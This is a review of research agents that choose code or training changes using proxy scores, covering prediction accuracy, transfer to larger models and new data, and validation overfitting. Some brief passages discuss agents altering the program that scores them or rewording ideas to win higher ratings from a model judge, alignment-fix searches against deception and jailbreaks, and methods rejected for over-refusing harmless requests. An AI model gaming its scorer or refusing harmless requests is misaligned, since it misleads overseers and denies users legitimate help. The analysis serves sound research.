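*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could tell which of two competing ideas from conference papers had done better on the papers' benchmarks. GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 52% of the time, and 77% after fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs. The 52% figure probably understates the model's ability, because the researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Independent coin flips would have scored 25% under this rule.

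On 45 pairs from language research, the fine-tuned system was right 64.4% of the time and a majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, a difference of only seven pairs. On unpublished ideas, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that language models picked the better of two solutions to a data problem 61.5% of the time after reading an analysis of the data. This corresponds to a tau of 0.23 and, in the normal model, a linear correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, the top-rated of ten solutions would be only about as good as the better of two solutions evaluated in full. Such ratings can still be useful when they take almost no compute. An agent that used them to decide what to run converged six times faster.

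Newer models predict experimental results better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three language models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working solutions for eight Kaggle competitions. Five models then predicted each new score from the code and the proposed change. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variance in outcomes and got the direction of the score change right 82% of the time. Those from two open-weight models explained only 13% and 18% of the variance. Models did not overrate their own ideas, which removes one worry about letting the same model propose and judge changes.

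Explaining 49% of the variance means a correlation of 0.7, but the correlation may be lower in a real search. Bansal and colleagues asked for half the changes to make the score worse, so the outcomes probably varied more than those of ordinary proposals. If real proposals varied half as much and the prediction errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to 0.44. However, noise lowered the measured correlation, because each change ran only once and part of the apparent prediction error was luck in the outcome.

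*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings inside a working agent. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model used a knockout tournament to choose which one to run. This raised the average score on 20 research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. When the system also ran small pilot experiments before choosing, the score rose to 0.729. Running all 15 programs and keeping the one with the best validation score gave 0.748, ignoring the extra computing time. Ratings alone therefore achieved about 42% of the gain from running all 15, and ratings with pilots about 70%.

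*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the clearest warning that expert ratings of a research idea may not predict how the finished project will be rated. In the study, 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a language model or a human expert. Expert reviewers, who did not know the source, rated the ideas beforehand, and other reviewers rated the finished projects. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average effectiveness rating fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for AI ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for human ideas. The Spearman correlation between the ratings before and after was 0.11 for AI ideas and -0.09 for human ideas.

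The optimizer's curse could explain part of the fall. The AI ideas came from a process that generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). That ranking favoured ideas that looked good on paper. But the experts did not do the ranking, so the curse would inflate their ratings only if they made some of the same errors as the ranking system.

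Another explanation from Si and colleagues is that reviewers of an untested idea often assumed it would work, while reviewers of a finished project looked at its results and baselines. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effectiveness ratings of human ideas hardly fell.

The weak correlations are less conclusive than the fall. With 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, a correlation has a sampling error of more than 0.2, and noise in both sets of ratings would hide some real agreement. Also, all the ideas were methods for prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

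*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language-model reviewers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviewers.

### Mixing ratings with results

Some systems keep using a rating of the design after the experiment has run. ASI-Arch, a 2025 system that searches for new language-model architectures, averages a language model's rating of the design with the improvement in training loss and the improvement on benchmarks.

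Whether the rating helps depends on how accurate it is. Suppose the two measured parts agree closely and have a correlation of 0.7 with the target, the rating has a correlation of $r_J$, and their errors are independent. If all three parts vary equally, the measured parts have twice the weight of the rating, and the average has a correlation of

$$r_{\text{mix}} = \frac{2(0.7) + r_J}{\sqrt{5 + 4(0.7)\,r_J}}$$

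A rating with $r_J = 0$ lowers the correlation from 0.7 to 0.63, while one with $r_J = 0.5$ raises it to 0.75. The rating improves the correlation only if $r_J$ is above about 0.29. ASI-Arch also compresses the two measured gains into a fixed range, which shrinks the differences among the strongest candidates and gives the rating more influence over which of them ranks first.

### Five predictions

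The mathematics of selection and the failures of architecture-search proxies lead to five predictions about research agents. Each depends on a premise that researchers can check separately.

1. Selected gains will shrink on re-evaluation. The premise is that scores vary from run to run and that agents report the same scores they used to choose. In the normal model, a fresh run of the winner keeps a share of its lead equal to the correlation between repeated runs, so a correlation of 0.6 means that 60% of the lead survives on average. If the score is also biased, the gain on the target is smaller still. The prediction is wrong if fresh runs reproduce the selected gains in full.

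2. Agents will select too many changes that speed up early learning. The premise is that a short run measures early progress and that learning curves cross. To test this, researchers can repeat the short runs to remove the effect of luck, then train accepted and rejected changes for much longer. The accepted changes should lose part of their remaining advantage.

3. Agents that share an evaluator will make the same mistakes. The premise is that the evaluator's errors depend on the kind of change and not only on the run. Suppose noise gives a useless change a 5% chance of acceptance. Two agents that try it independently will both accept it one time in 400, while a strong bias could make both accept it almost every time. The false discoveries of agents with the same evaluator should therefore overlap more than those of agents with different ones.

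4. Proxies will separate good ideas from bad ones better than they identify the best idea. The premise is that the best ideas differ by less than the proxy's typical error. A fair test has to allow for the drop in correlation that the normal model already predicts among the top candidates.

5. A proxy that works in one setting may fail in the next. The premise is that its accuracy depends on how much the candidates differ and on whether its biases happen to suit the setting.

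Some evidence already supports the last prediction. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81% of the variance on one competition and 2% on another, though each had only about 34 ideas. Wang and colleagues give an example of why this can happen. They tested a simple predictor that looks up similar past experiments, and it predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would help in a new setting because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But the new setting already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. A language model with no past records predicted the loss almost exactly.

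### Where the analogy could break down

The prediction that gains will shrink is stronger for research agents than for architecture searches, because agents stack changes on top of one another, while searches usually rank separate candidates. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless changes, and each run's score has random noise with a standard deviation of one point. On average, about four of the changes will set a new record and stay in the code, and the final record will overstate the code's true performance by about 2.5 points. A change that truly improves the score by one point has about a 7% chance of beating that record in a single run, so the agent will probably discard it.

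Stacking also moves the code further from the setting in which anyone checked the proxy, so the proxy is more likely to fail. But the difficulty of finding the best idea matters less, because an agent that improves its code step by step needs only a change that beats the current version. It is easier to predict whether a change will help than how much.

Agents can read logs and diagnose failures, which should weaken the predictions about luck and early learning. An agent can see that a loss curve is flattening or that a good idea failed because of a bug, while a standard architecture search receives only a score. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 long research tasks and found that experience usually helped on later attempts at the same task but sometimes passed on misleading conclusions. Experience from other tasks raised one model's average score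 by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered another's by 0.017. Logs also can't reveal an error in something the experiment never measured, so they offer little protection against a biased evaluator.

Agents can also design their own checks, which weakens the predictions if the checks have different errors from the main score. Foster and colleagues' pilot experiments are an encouraging example. *ArchPilot* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting an agent invent new proxies. The system trains each candidate for one epoch on a tenth of the data and combines several validation scores. It adjusts the scores' weights to match full training runs once it has at least five, which is very few for setting even three weights. A new proxy has no influence until there are enough full runs to calibrate it. The system beat 66% of human teams on average, compared with 60% for the better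 of two earlier agents.

Letting agents choose their own checks can also make selection errors worse. Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues, in *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, point out that scores are not comparable when each candidate defines its own evaluation. A candidate could then win because its test was easy. They instead use an external proxy that tests every candidate under the same conditions and becomes more thorough as the search narrows. This method produced a record result on one task, but in a single run.

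The last difference strengthens the predictions most, because an agent that writes code may be able to alter the program that scores it, which an architecture can't do. Even if such exploits were rare, selection would favour them over real improvements, as with the one faulty candidate in 10,000 in the earlier example.

An agent can also influence a language model that rates its ideas by changing how it describes them. Wen and colleagues tested a simple version of this by adding the names of ten famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and their system was robust to this. That test is much easier than facing an agent that can try thousands of descriptions and keep the highest-rated one.

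## Whether agents' findings hold on larger models and new data

Several teams have taken changes that an agent selected in low-compute runs and tried them on larger models, other datasets or both. These experiments mainly test the prediction that a proxy that works in one setting may fail in another. Some also show whether a proxy can identify the best idea.

### Autoresearch on a model twice as deep

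In March 2026 Karpathy left an agent running for two days on *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), his small open project for training language models. The agent tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer model, a size that nanochat trains in roughly five minutes, and about 20 lowered the validation loss. Karpathy then applied those changes to a larger model, and Fortune (2026) reports that it trained 11% faster.

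The test on the larger model used a different measure from the search. Nanochat's leaderboard records how many hours a machine with eight GPUs needs to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of language tests called CORE. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a retelling of Karpathy's post, reports that the time for a 24-layer model fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11%. Earlier record-breaking changes to nanochat had cut the time by 4%, 5% and 27%, the last by switching to a better dataset.

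In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy described a second round that cut the time again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in a related project. It returned mostly tuning changes, but also new architecture changes, some of which helped.

Luck explains few of the changes the agent kept. If all 700 changes it tried had been useless, luck would have produced only about six new records. Garry's List reports a larger run that kept 29 of 276 changes, when luck would have produced about five.

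The gains may have carried over because nanochat adjusts its settings to the model's size. The user chooses the number of layers, and the code calculates the width, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Qiu and colleagues found that new optimisers kept their advantage at larger sizes only with scaling rules of this kind. Doubling the depth multiplies the weights in the layers by about $2 \times 2^2 = 8$ if width grows in proportion, so the change in size here was large. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the automatic adjustments switched off, so this explanation is untested.

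The 11% is for all the changes together, so a few of them may not have helped the larger model, or may even have slowed it down. The documentation on Mintlify also warns that the CORE score can be noisy. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that some gains from one session did not replicate in the next and that Karpathy called them "fragile". This second-hand account fits the prediction that selected gains shrink when they are measured again.

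Karpathy's result can't show whether short runs favour changes that speed up early learning, because it includes no comparison on the larger model with the roughly 680 rejected changes.

### From chat preferences to mathematics, code and production

A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced the weak-to-strong study, in which nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Wen and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters as the weak teacher and one with 4 billion as the strong student. The student had to judge which of two chat answers was better. The score was the performance gap recovered,

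$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{strong}} - A_{\text{weak}}}$$

where each $A$ is performance on test data and $A_{\text{strong}}$ is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student could reach 80% with correct labels and a new method gets it to 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The test data included datasets the agents had not trained on, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see each score. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many attempts on the same test, so the optimizer's curse applies.

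For a more independent test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to new tasks, checking mathematics solutions and checking code, allowing new settings but no changes to the method. The highest-scoring idea worked on both tasks, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. This second idea depends heavily on the strong model's judgements before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

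The team also tried one of the top ideas, which had a PGR of 0.78, at production scale. The method uses several differently worded prompts to have the strong model choose between answers. It combines these choices with the weak labels to estimate the probability that each label is correct, trains the student on the estimates, and repeats the process with the student's improved predictions. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat comparisons, the method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

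Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the first step, where the production model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they failed to draw out the model's full ability because they only had it choose A or B in a single token. Letting it reason before choosing might have given a stronger signal, but they did not try that. Their explanation is more plausible because the method that failed on code also depended on the strong model's untrained judgement. But the production test changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so any of these could have caused the failure.

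Both failures support the prediction that a proxy's success depends on the setting. The methods scored highly on chat preferences, where the strong model's first judgements were informative, but that result did not test whether they would still work when those judgements were poor.

Selection on small models can also reject ideas that would work on large ones. In the same study, ideas based on reinforcement learning or on learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed. Wen and colleagues suggest that the small models were too weak to benefit, but they did not test those ideas on larger models.

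### Fixes for ten alignment failures

The largest test of transfer so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from August 2026. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours, training models of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes per attempt.

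Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On benchmark $b$, the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved was

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. The agents optimised the geometric mean of these fractions, which punishes uneven results. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a method that fails to improve any one benchmark gets zero. Methods also had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

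Chen and colleagues then checked the methods in three ways.

- For every failure, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.
- The team took the leading methods for each failure, chose the one that did best on the unseen benchmark, and repeated the training on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement held in all ten cases.
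- The chosen methods also reduced the bad behaviour in almost every test with Petri, an automated audit. In Petri, one language model invents a scenario and holds a conversation with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

These results are strong evidence that agents' findings do not usually fail outside the search. However, a method only had to beat no training to count as a success, and the check on general abilities was loose. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but the methods still passed because the test could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

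It is harder to tell whether methods that scored higher in the search also did better in the audit. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. A lower audit score indicates a safer result.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
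| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The search score separated bad methods from decent ones but was little help in identifying the best of the decent ones. The earlier prediction about identifying the best idea implies this pattern, but the flattening is stronger than the normal model explains. If both scores were normally distributed, moving from the median method to the winner should improve the audit score about as much as moving from the 1st percentile to the median. On deception, the lower step improved the audit score by 2.7 points, while the upper step worsened it by 0.3 points.

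Prompt injection is less informative because a score of 2.1 is already close to the minimum of 1. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the benefit stops or only slows, and the search scores may bunch near the top.

A small side experiment gave another sign of the same problem. The team reran the search on two failures and accepted only proposals that a language model rated as sufficiently surprising. On sycophancy, the new winner scored higher on the benchmark than the original winner but did worse in the audit, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the two winners had similar benchmark scores, but the new one was far safer. The benchmark scores did not indicate in either case which method would do better in the audit.

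### One benchmark against several

Chen and colleagues also tested why their methods carried over. They had one team of agents work on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing, and scored the team's methods on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on another. On a third it closed -11.9%, which means it did worse than no training.

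A larger experiment on jailbreaks had three teams of eight agents, with each team scored on a different benchmark. The agents trained and scored 453 methods. In the three teams, the median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on its own benchmark. Each team's winning method then went through three checks that had not counted toward its score, and its average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero.

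Averaging over different benchmarks can remove bias that repeated runs of the same benchmark can't. Suppose benchmark $j$ measures $P_j = T + C + B_j$, where $T$ is the target, $C$ is a bias that all the benchmarks share and $B_j$ is a bias of that benchmark alone. If the biases are independent of one another and of the target, the average of $m$ benchmarks has a correlation with the target of

$$r_m = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_C^2 + \sigma_B^2/m}}$$

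The table starts from benchmarks that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target.

| Benchmarks | No shared bias | Half the bias shared (by variance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The agents' score was a geometric mean instead of a plain average, which pushes even harder towards methods that improve every benchmark.

Jailbreak benchmarks share a bias, because a model that refuses everything scores excellently on all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests too often. On two individual benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80.1% and 95.2% of the gap, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted ones. Testing on harmless requests exposed this fault, which a fourth or fifth jailbreak benchmark would not have done.

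The same bias appeared when the agents worked directly on larger models. Two teams of twelve agents spent a week improving models with 32 and 72 billion parameters on ten safety measures at once. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 on a combined scale and the best rejected one scored 48.0. The rejected method was safer on nine of the ten measures, but it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods rejected on that model, 69 had this fault.

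### The production checkpoint

In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agents could create training data but could not change the training method. They tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best, which used about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the safety gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

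The result shows that the search works on a production-grade model, but it doesn't test transfer, because the agents optimised the Petri score on the production checkpoint itself and the 65% is also a Petri score. The winner of more than 50 attempts will have benefited somewhat from luck and from any biases in the audit. In the main experiments, the team did not use Petri to select anything, so the audit was an independent check.

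The early checkpoint the agents started from had also received some training on alignment-relevant data. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model might still need.

### Training choices that reversed

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) reports the clearest reversals. Over ten weeks, a single agent ran about 100 experiments on a vision transformer whose attention compares channels instead of image positions, using the same keep-or-restore rule as autoresearch. The agent first worked with a 5.8-million-parameter model on CIFAR-10, then with a 22-million-parameter model on CIFAR-100.

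Three of its decisions from the first stage turned out to be wrong in the second. All three concern regularisation, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its training data. Mixup blends pairs of training images, label smoothing makes the training labels slightly less certain, and drop-path randomly skips parts of the network during training. The table shows how each technique changed accuracy, in percentage points.

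| Technique | 5.8 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | 22 million parameters, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | -0.68 | 0.77 |
| Label smoothing | -0.13 | 0.30 |
| Drop-path | -0.46 | 0.60 |

The agent carried its old settings over to the larger network without noticing that they might no longer be right. It began retesting them only after the researchers told it to retune the training at the new scale. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which each finding was tested and rechecking the most important findings whenever those conditions change.

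This study cannot show whether the larger network or the change of dataset caused the reversals. Both make regularisation more useful, because a larger network can memorise more and CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, leaving 500 images per class instead of 5,000. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that differences in how they evaluated the two stages may also have contributed.

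Random variation could explain the smallest effect, the 0.13 points for label smoothing. Each result comes from a single run, and a new random seed typically changed the results of Yang and colleagues' DARTS networks by at least that much. The effects of mixup and drop-path are larger than any change they saw from a new seed, though this network's results may vary more between seeds.

Deeper networks beat wider ones with the same number of parameters in both stages, so at least one finding about the architecture held after the move. The reversals still support the prediction that a proxy can fail in a new setting, but they don't show that a larger model was enough to make it fail.

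### Visible and hidden settings

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to test whether agents' improvements generalise. It has 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task the agent may edit one component, such as an optimiser or a loss function, and the result is evaluated in at least three settings that differ in dataset, environment or model size. The overall score is again a geometric mean across the settings.

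Five models were run on the full benchmark. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 after revising its method using up to three test runs, compared with 42.6 for the strongest human methods. Newer models probably score higher. Lyu and colleagues marked one setting in each task as unlike the others. For most models, the gap between that setting and the rest shrank as the agents revised their work, so a few rounds of revision did not make their methods more specialised.

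Much heavier optimisation had the opposite effect. On a few quick tasks, Lyu and colleagues tried an evolutionary search over programs and a procedure that keeps training the language model on its own experimental results. Both methods received scores from only two of the three settings. Performance declined in the hidden setting, though it held steady or improved in the visible ones.

Gao and colleagues saw a similar fall as they selected from more answers, so selection pressure is a natural explanation. This is still a conjecture, because the heavy and light searches also differed in their tasks and in which scores the agents could see.

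The benchmark also tested whether agents could choose their own proxies. On five language-model pretraining tasks, the normal rules allowed three full runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In the alternative version, agents had the compute of two such runs and could divide it as they liked among models with 51 to 345 million parameters. This was enough for about 13 runs at the smallest size with the same number of training tokens. Four of the five agents did worse in this version than under the normal rules.

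Lyu and colleagues chose the benchmark's own reduced settings by a stricter rule, accepting a smaller setting only if it ranked the existing human methods in their published order. This is a useful minimum requirement, though a proxy that ranks known methods correctly can still misrank a new one.

### An internal score that stopped tracking the target

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), a project at Amazon, used agents to improve the training of a 30-billion-parameter model for a public reasoning contest. Eight agents worked in each of four rounds. The table shows their internal development score, which is the proxy, and their external score on the contest's leaderboard.

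| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the first two rounds, the internal score predicted the leaderboard score very well. In the third, the agents concentrated on equation problems, the model's weakest subject, and raised the internal score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score rose by 0.09, but the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. Giving equation problems less weight in training then lowered the internal score on them without hurting the leaderboard score.

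In response, the system changed its own policy. In the fourth round it looked for changes that might lower the internal score but improve the leaderboard score, and it finished eighth of about 4,000 entries. Shi and colleagues consider this the most important result, but it comes from a single campaign, and the last two leaderboard gains were only 0.01 each. The system could recognise the problem only because it saw the leaderboard score after every round, since the third round would have looked like its greatest success on the internal score alone.

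### What separates the successes from the failures

The increase in model size does not explain why some findings held on larger models and others did not. Karpathy's changes worked on a model with perhaps eight times as many weights in its layers, and Chen and colleagues' methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the effect of Safdar and Saadeldin's settings reversed on a network only 3.8 times as large.

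New data is a better candidate. The table compares the main tests.

| Finding | Larger model? | New data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch's 20 changes | Yes | No | 11% less training time |
| Best weak-to-strong idea | No | Yes | Worked on mathematics and code |
| Second weak-to-strong idea | No | Yes | Worked on mathematics, failed on code |
| Weak-to-strong idea in production | Yes | Yes | 0.5 points better, within noise |
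| Alignment fixes, unseen benchmark | No | Yes | Better than no training in all ten cases |
| Alignment fixes, larger models | Yes | No | Better than no training in all ten cases |
| Alignment fixes found with one benchmark | No | Yes | Little or no average improvement |
| Regularisation settings | Yes | Yes | Three reversed |

Every failure in the table involved new data, and both tests that changed only model size succeeded. But two successes are too few to show that a change in size doesn't cause failures. In human research, Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the advantage of new optimisers shrank as models grew, even though the kind of data stayed the same. New data doesn't always cause failure either, since the best weak-to-strong idea and the ten alignment fixes still worked on it.

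Whether a finding holds probably also depends on the type of change. The best amount of regularisation depends on how easily the network can memorise its data, so a fixed setting is likely to be wrong for another model or dataset. A method that relies on a model's existing knowledge can work only where the model has that knowledge. Changes that make training more efficient may be less sensitive to the model and data, particularly if the code rescales the settings automatically. These explanations fit the cases, but no team has compared different types of change under the same conditions.

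The number of measures optimised together is the best-supported factor, because Chen and colleagues tested it directly. Their agents found methods that worked on an unseen benchmark when they searched with several benchmarks, but mostly failed to when they searched with only one. However, the evidence covers only two alignment failures, and the jailbreak experiment differed from the main one in more than the number of benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues' results show that two visible settings may be too few under heavy optimisation.

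All these tests examined only changes that an agent had accepted, so they don't show how many good ideas agents rejected because of poor proxy scores.

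## Repeated scoring, random seeds and gaming of the score

An agent's results can be misleading even when the model and data stay the same, because the agent uses the same score hundreds of times. Each time it keeps a change that scored well, it selects for good luck as well as good ideas. This luck comes partly from the random seed of the training run and partly from which examples are in the validation set.

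### One hundred useless changes

Take again the agent that tries 100 useless changes, where the noise in each run's score has a standard deviation of one point. The agent runs the starting code once, then keeps any change that beats the best score so far. The latest of $t$ runs is the best of them with probability $1/t$, so the expected number of useless changes kept is

$$\sum_{t=2}^{101}\frac{1}{t} \approx 4.2$$

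On average, the final record is too high by $m_{101} \approx 2.5$ points. Half of the false discoveries come from the first 11 changes, when the record is still easy to beat.

The obvious remedy is to measure the best code again. This makes the final score more accurate, but it also lets in more useless changes, because a fresh score is easier to beat than a record inflated by luck.

| What the agent does with the best score | Useless changes kept | Apparent gain at the end (points) |
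|---|---|---|
| Stores it and never re-measures | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Re-runs each winner once and stores the new score | about 22 | about 1.35 |
| Re-runs the current code before every comparison | 50 | 0 |

The second rule still overstates the gain because a winner with a lucky second run can hold its place for a long time, while one with an unlucky second run soon loses it. Under the third rule, each useless change wins half the time, by an average of 1.13 points. An agent that added up its 50 winning margins would report an improvement of 56 points, even though a fresh run of the final code shows no gain.

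Fresh comparisons detect real improvements much more often. A change that adds one point has a 76% chance of beating a fresh run of the current code, but only about an 8% chance of beating the old record after 100 useless changes. But a change that makes the code one point worse also passes a fresh comparison 24% of the time, while it would beat the old record only about once in 2,000 times. Requiring a two-point margin in fresh comparisons would cut the number of useless changes that pass from 50 to about eight, but only 24% of real one-point improvements would then pass.

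### How a validation set wears out

Running the code with new seeds does not remove the luck in the validation set, because every run faces the same examples. If someone chooses $k$ models before seeing any scores and tests them on $n$ examples, then with 95% probability every measured accuracy is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. With 10,000 examples, $\varepsilon$ is 2.0 percentage points for 100 models and 2.5 for 10,000 models, so testing many models does little harm.

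The guarantee fails when each new model depends on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how large the error can become when someone submits random guesses and then combines those that happened to score well. Each of these guesses agrees slightly with the hidden labels by accident, and combining them adds up the agreements. The resulting bias grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. With $k = 400$ submissions and $n = 4{,}000$ examples, these are 0.32 and 0.04, ignoring constant factors. In the paper's simulation, the combined guess looked much better than chance on the 4,000 examples used for scoring, but was no better than chance on 8,000 others. A research agent might do a milder version of this when it stacks many small improvements or averages its best models.

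Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, limits what submitters can learn from their scores. If a new score beats the previous best by more than a threshold $\eta$, the mechanism reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best. An error rate between 0 and 1 can improve by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden labels. With a suitable threshold, the error in the reported best score is at most of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. No method can guarantee an error smaller than order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$.

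Because $\eta$ is hard to choose in advance, a second version of the Ladder sets the threshold to $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two models' errors on individual examples. Blum and Hardt tested this version on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest. The ranking hardly changed, and the few differences among the top ten were not statistically significant. The Ladder therefore did no harm in an ordinary contest, but this one had little overfitting to prevent. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) points out that the Ladder still leaks information through the best scores it releases, and proposes reporting an estimate from randomly resampled data instead.

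An agent that stores its best score, never re-measures it, and looks only at whether each change beat it is using a Ladder with a threshold of zero. This explains why so few useless changes passed in the first row of the table. But the Ladder does not protect against lucky seeds. A lucky seed can produce a network that is better on new examples as well as old ones, and the Ladder will rightly accept that network. The code change still did nothing, so the next training run will not repeat the gain.

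### Why real benchmarks lasted longer

Repeated use of public benchmarks has caused less overfitting than this theory allows. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Kaggle splits its test data into a public part, which supplies scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would have kept rising while their private scores stalled, but in most competitions the two rose together. The top 10% of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically below one percentage point.

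The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or public and private data of different kinds. One public test set had 90 examples, and another competition's data came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. A later history of the site, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance.

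The formula for $\varepsilon$ shows how much the size of the test set matters. The busiest accuracy competition in the 2019 study had about 35,000 submissions and 249,000 public examples, which gives a limit of 0.5 points. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged a real risk of overfitting. The limit for that test is 25 points, even if nobody used earlier scores to choose later submissions.

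Research agents can submit far more often than human contestants, which could make them overfit the validation set more. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this with Claude agents on eight datasets, for tasks including image classification and language modelling. The agents ran for up to several hundred rounds without direct access to the validation examples. On all eight datasets, their validation scores stayed close to their scores on held-out data.

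The team then replaced the score with a single bit that told the agent only whether its latest model was a new best. The agents did as well as before or slightly better. This version also has a guarantee, because the agent's final model can depend on the validation data only through the sequence of bits. With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million ways to arrive at a seventh improvement. If we use that number in place of $k$ and allow for checks on all seven improvements, the limit on the gap with 5,000 validation examples is 4.7 points. The observed gaps on the classification tasks were at most 1.9 points.

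Bertran and colleagues think agents overfit so little because good strategies are easy to describe. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a 32-token summary of each successful strategy, but no access to the validation set. The fresh agent matched the original within their tolerance in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short has little room for accidental details of the validation data.

### Noise and overfitting on MLE-bench

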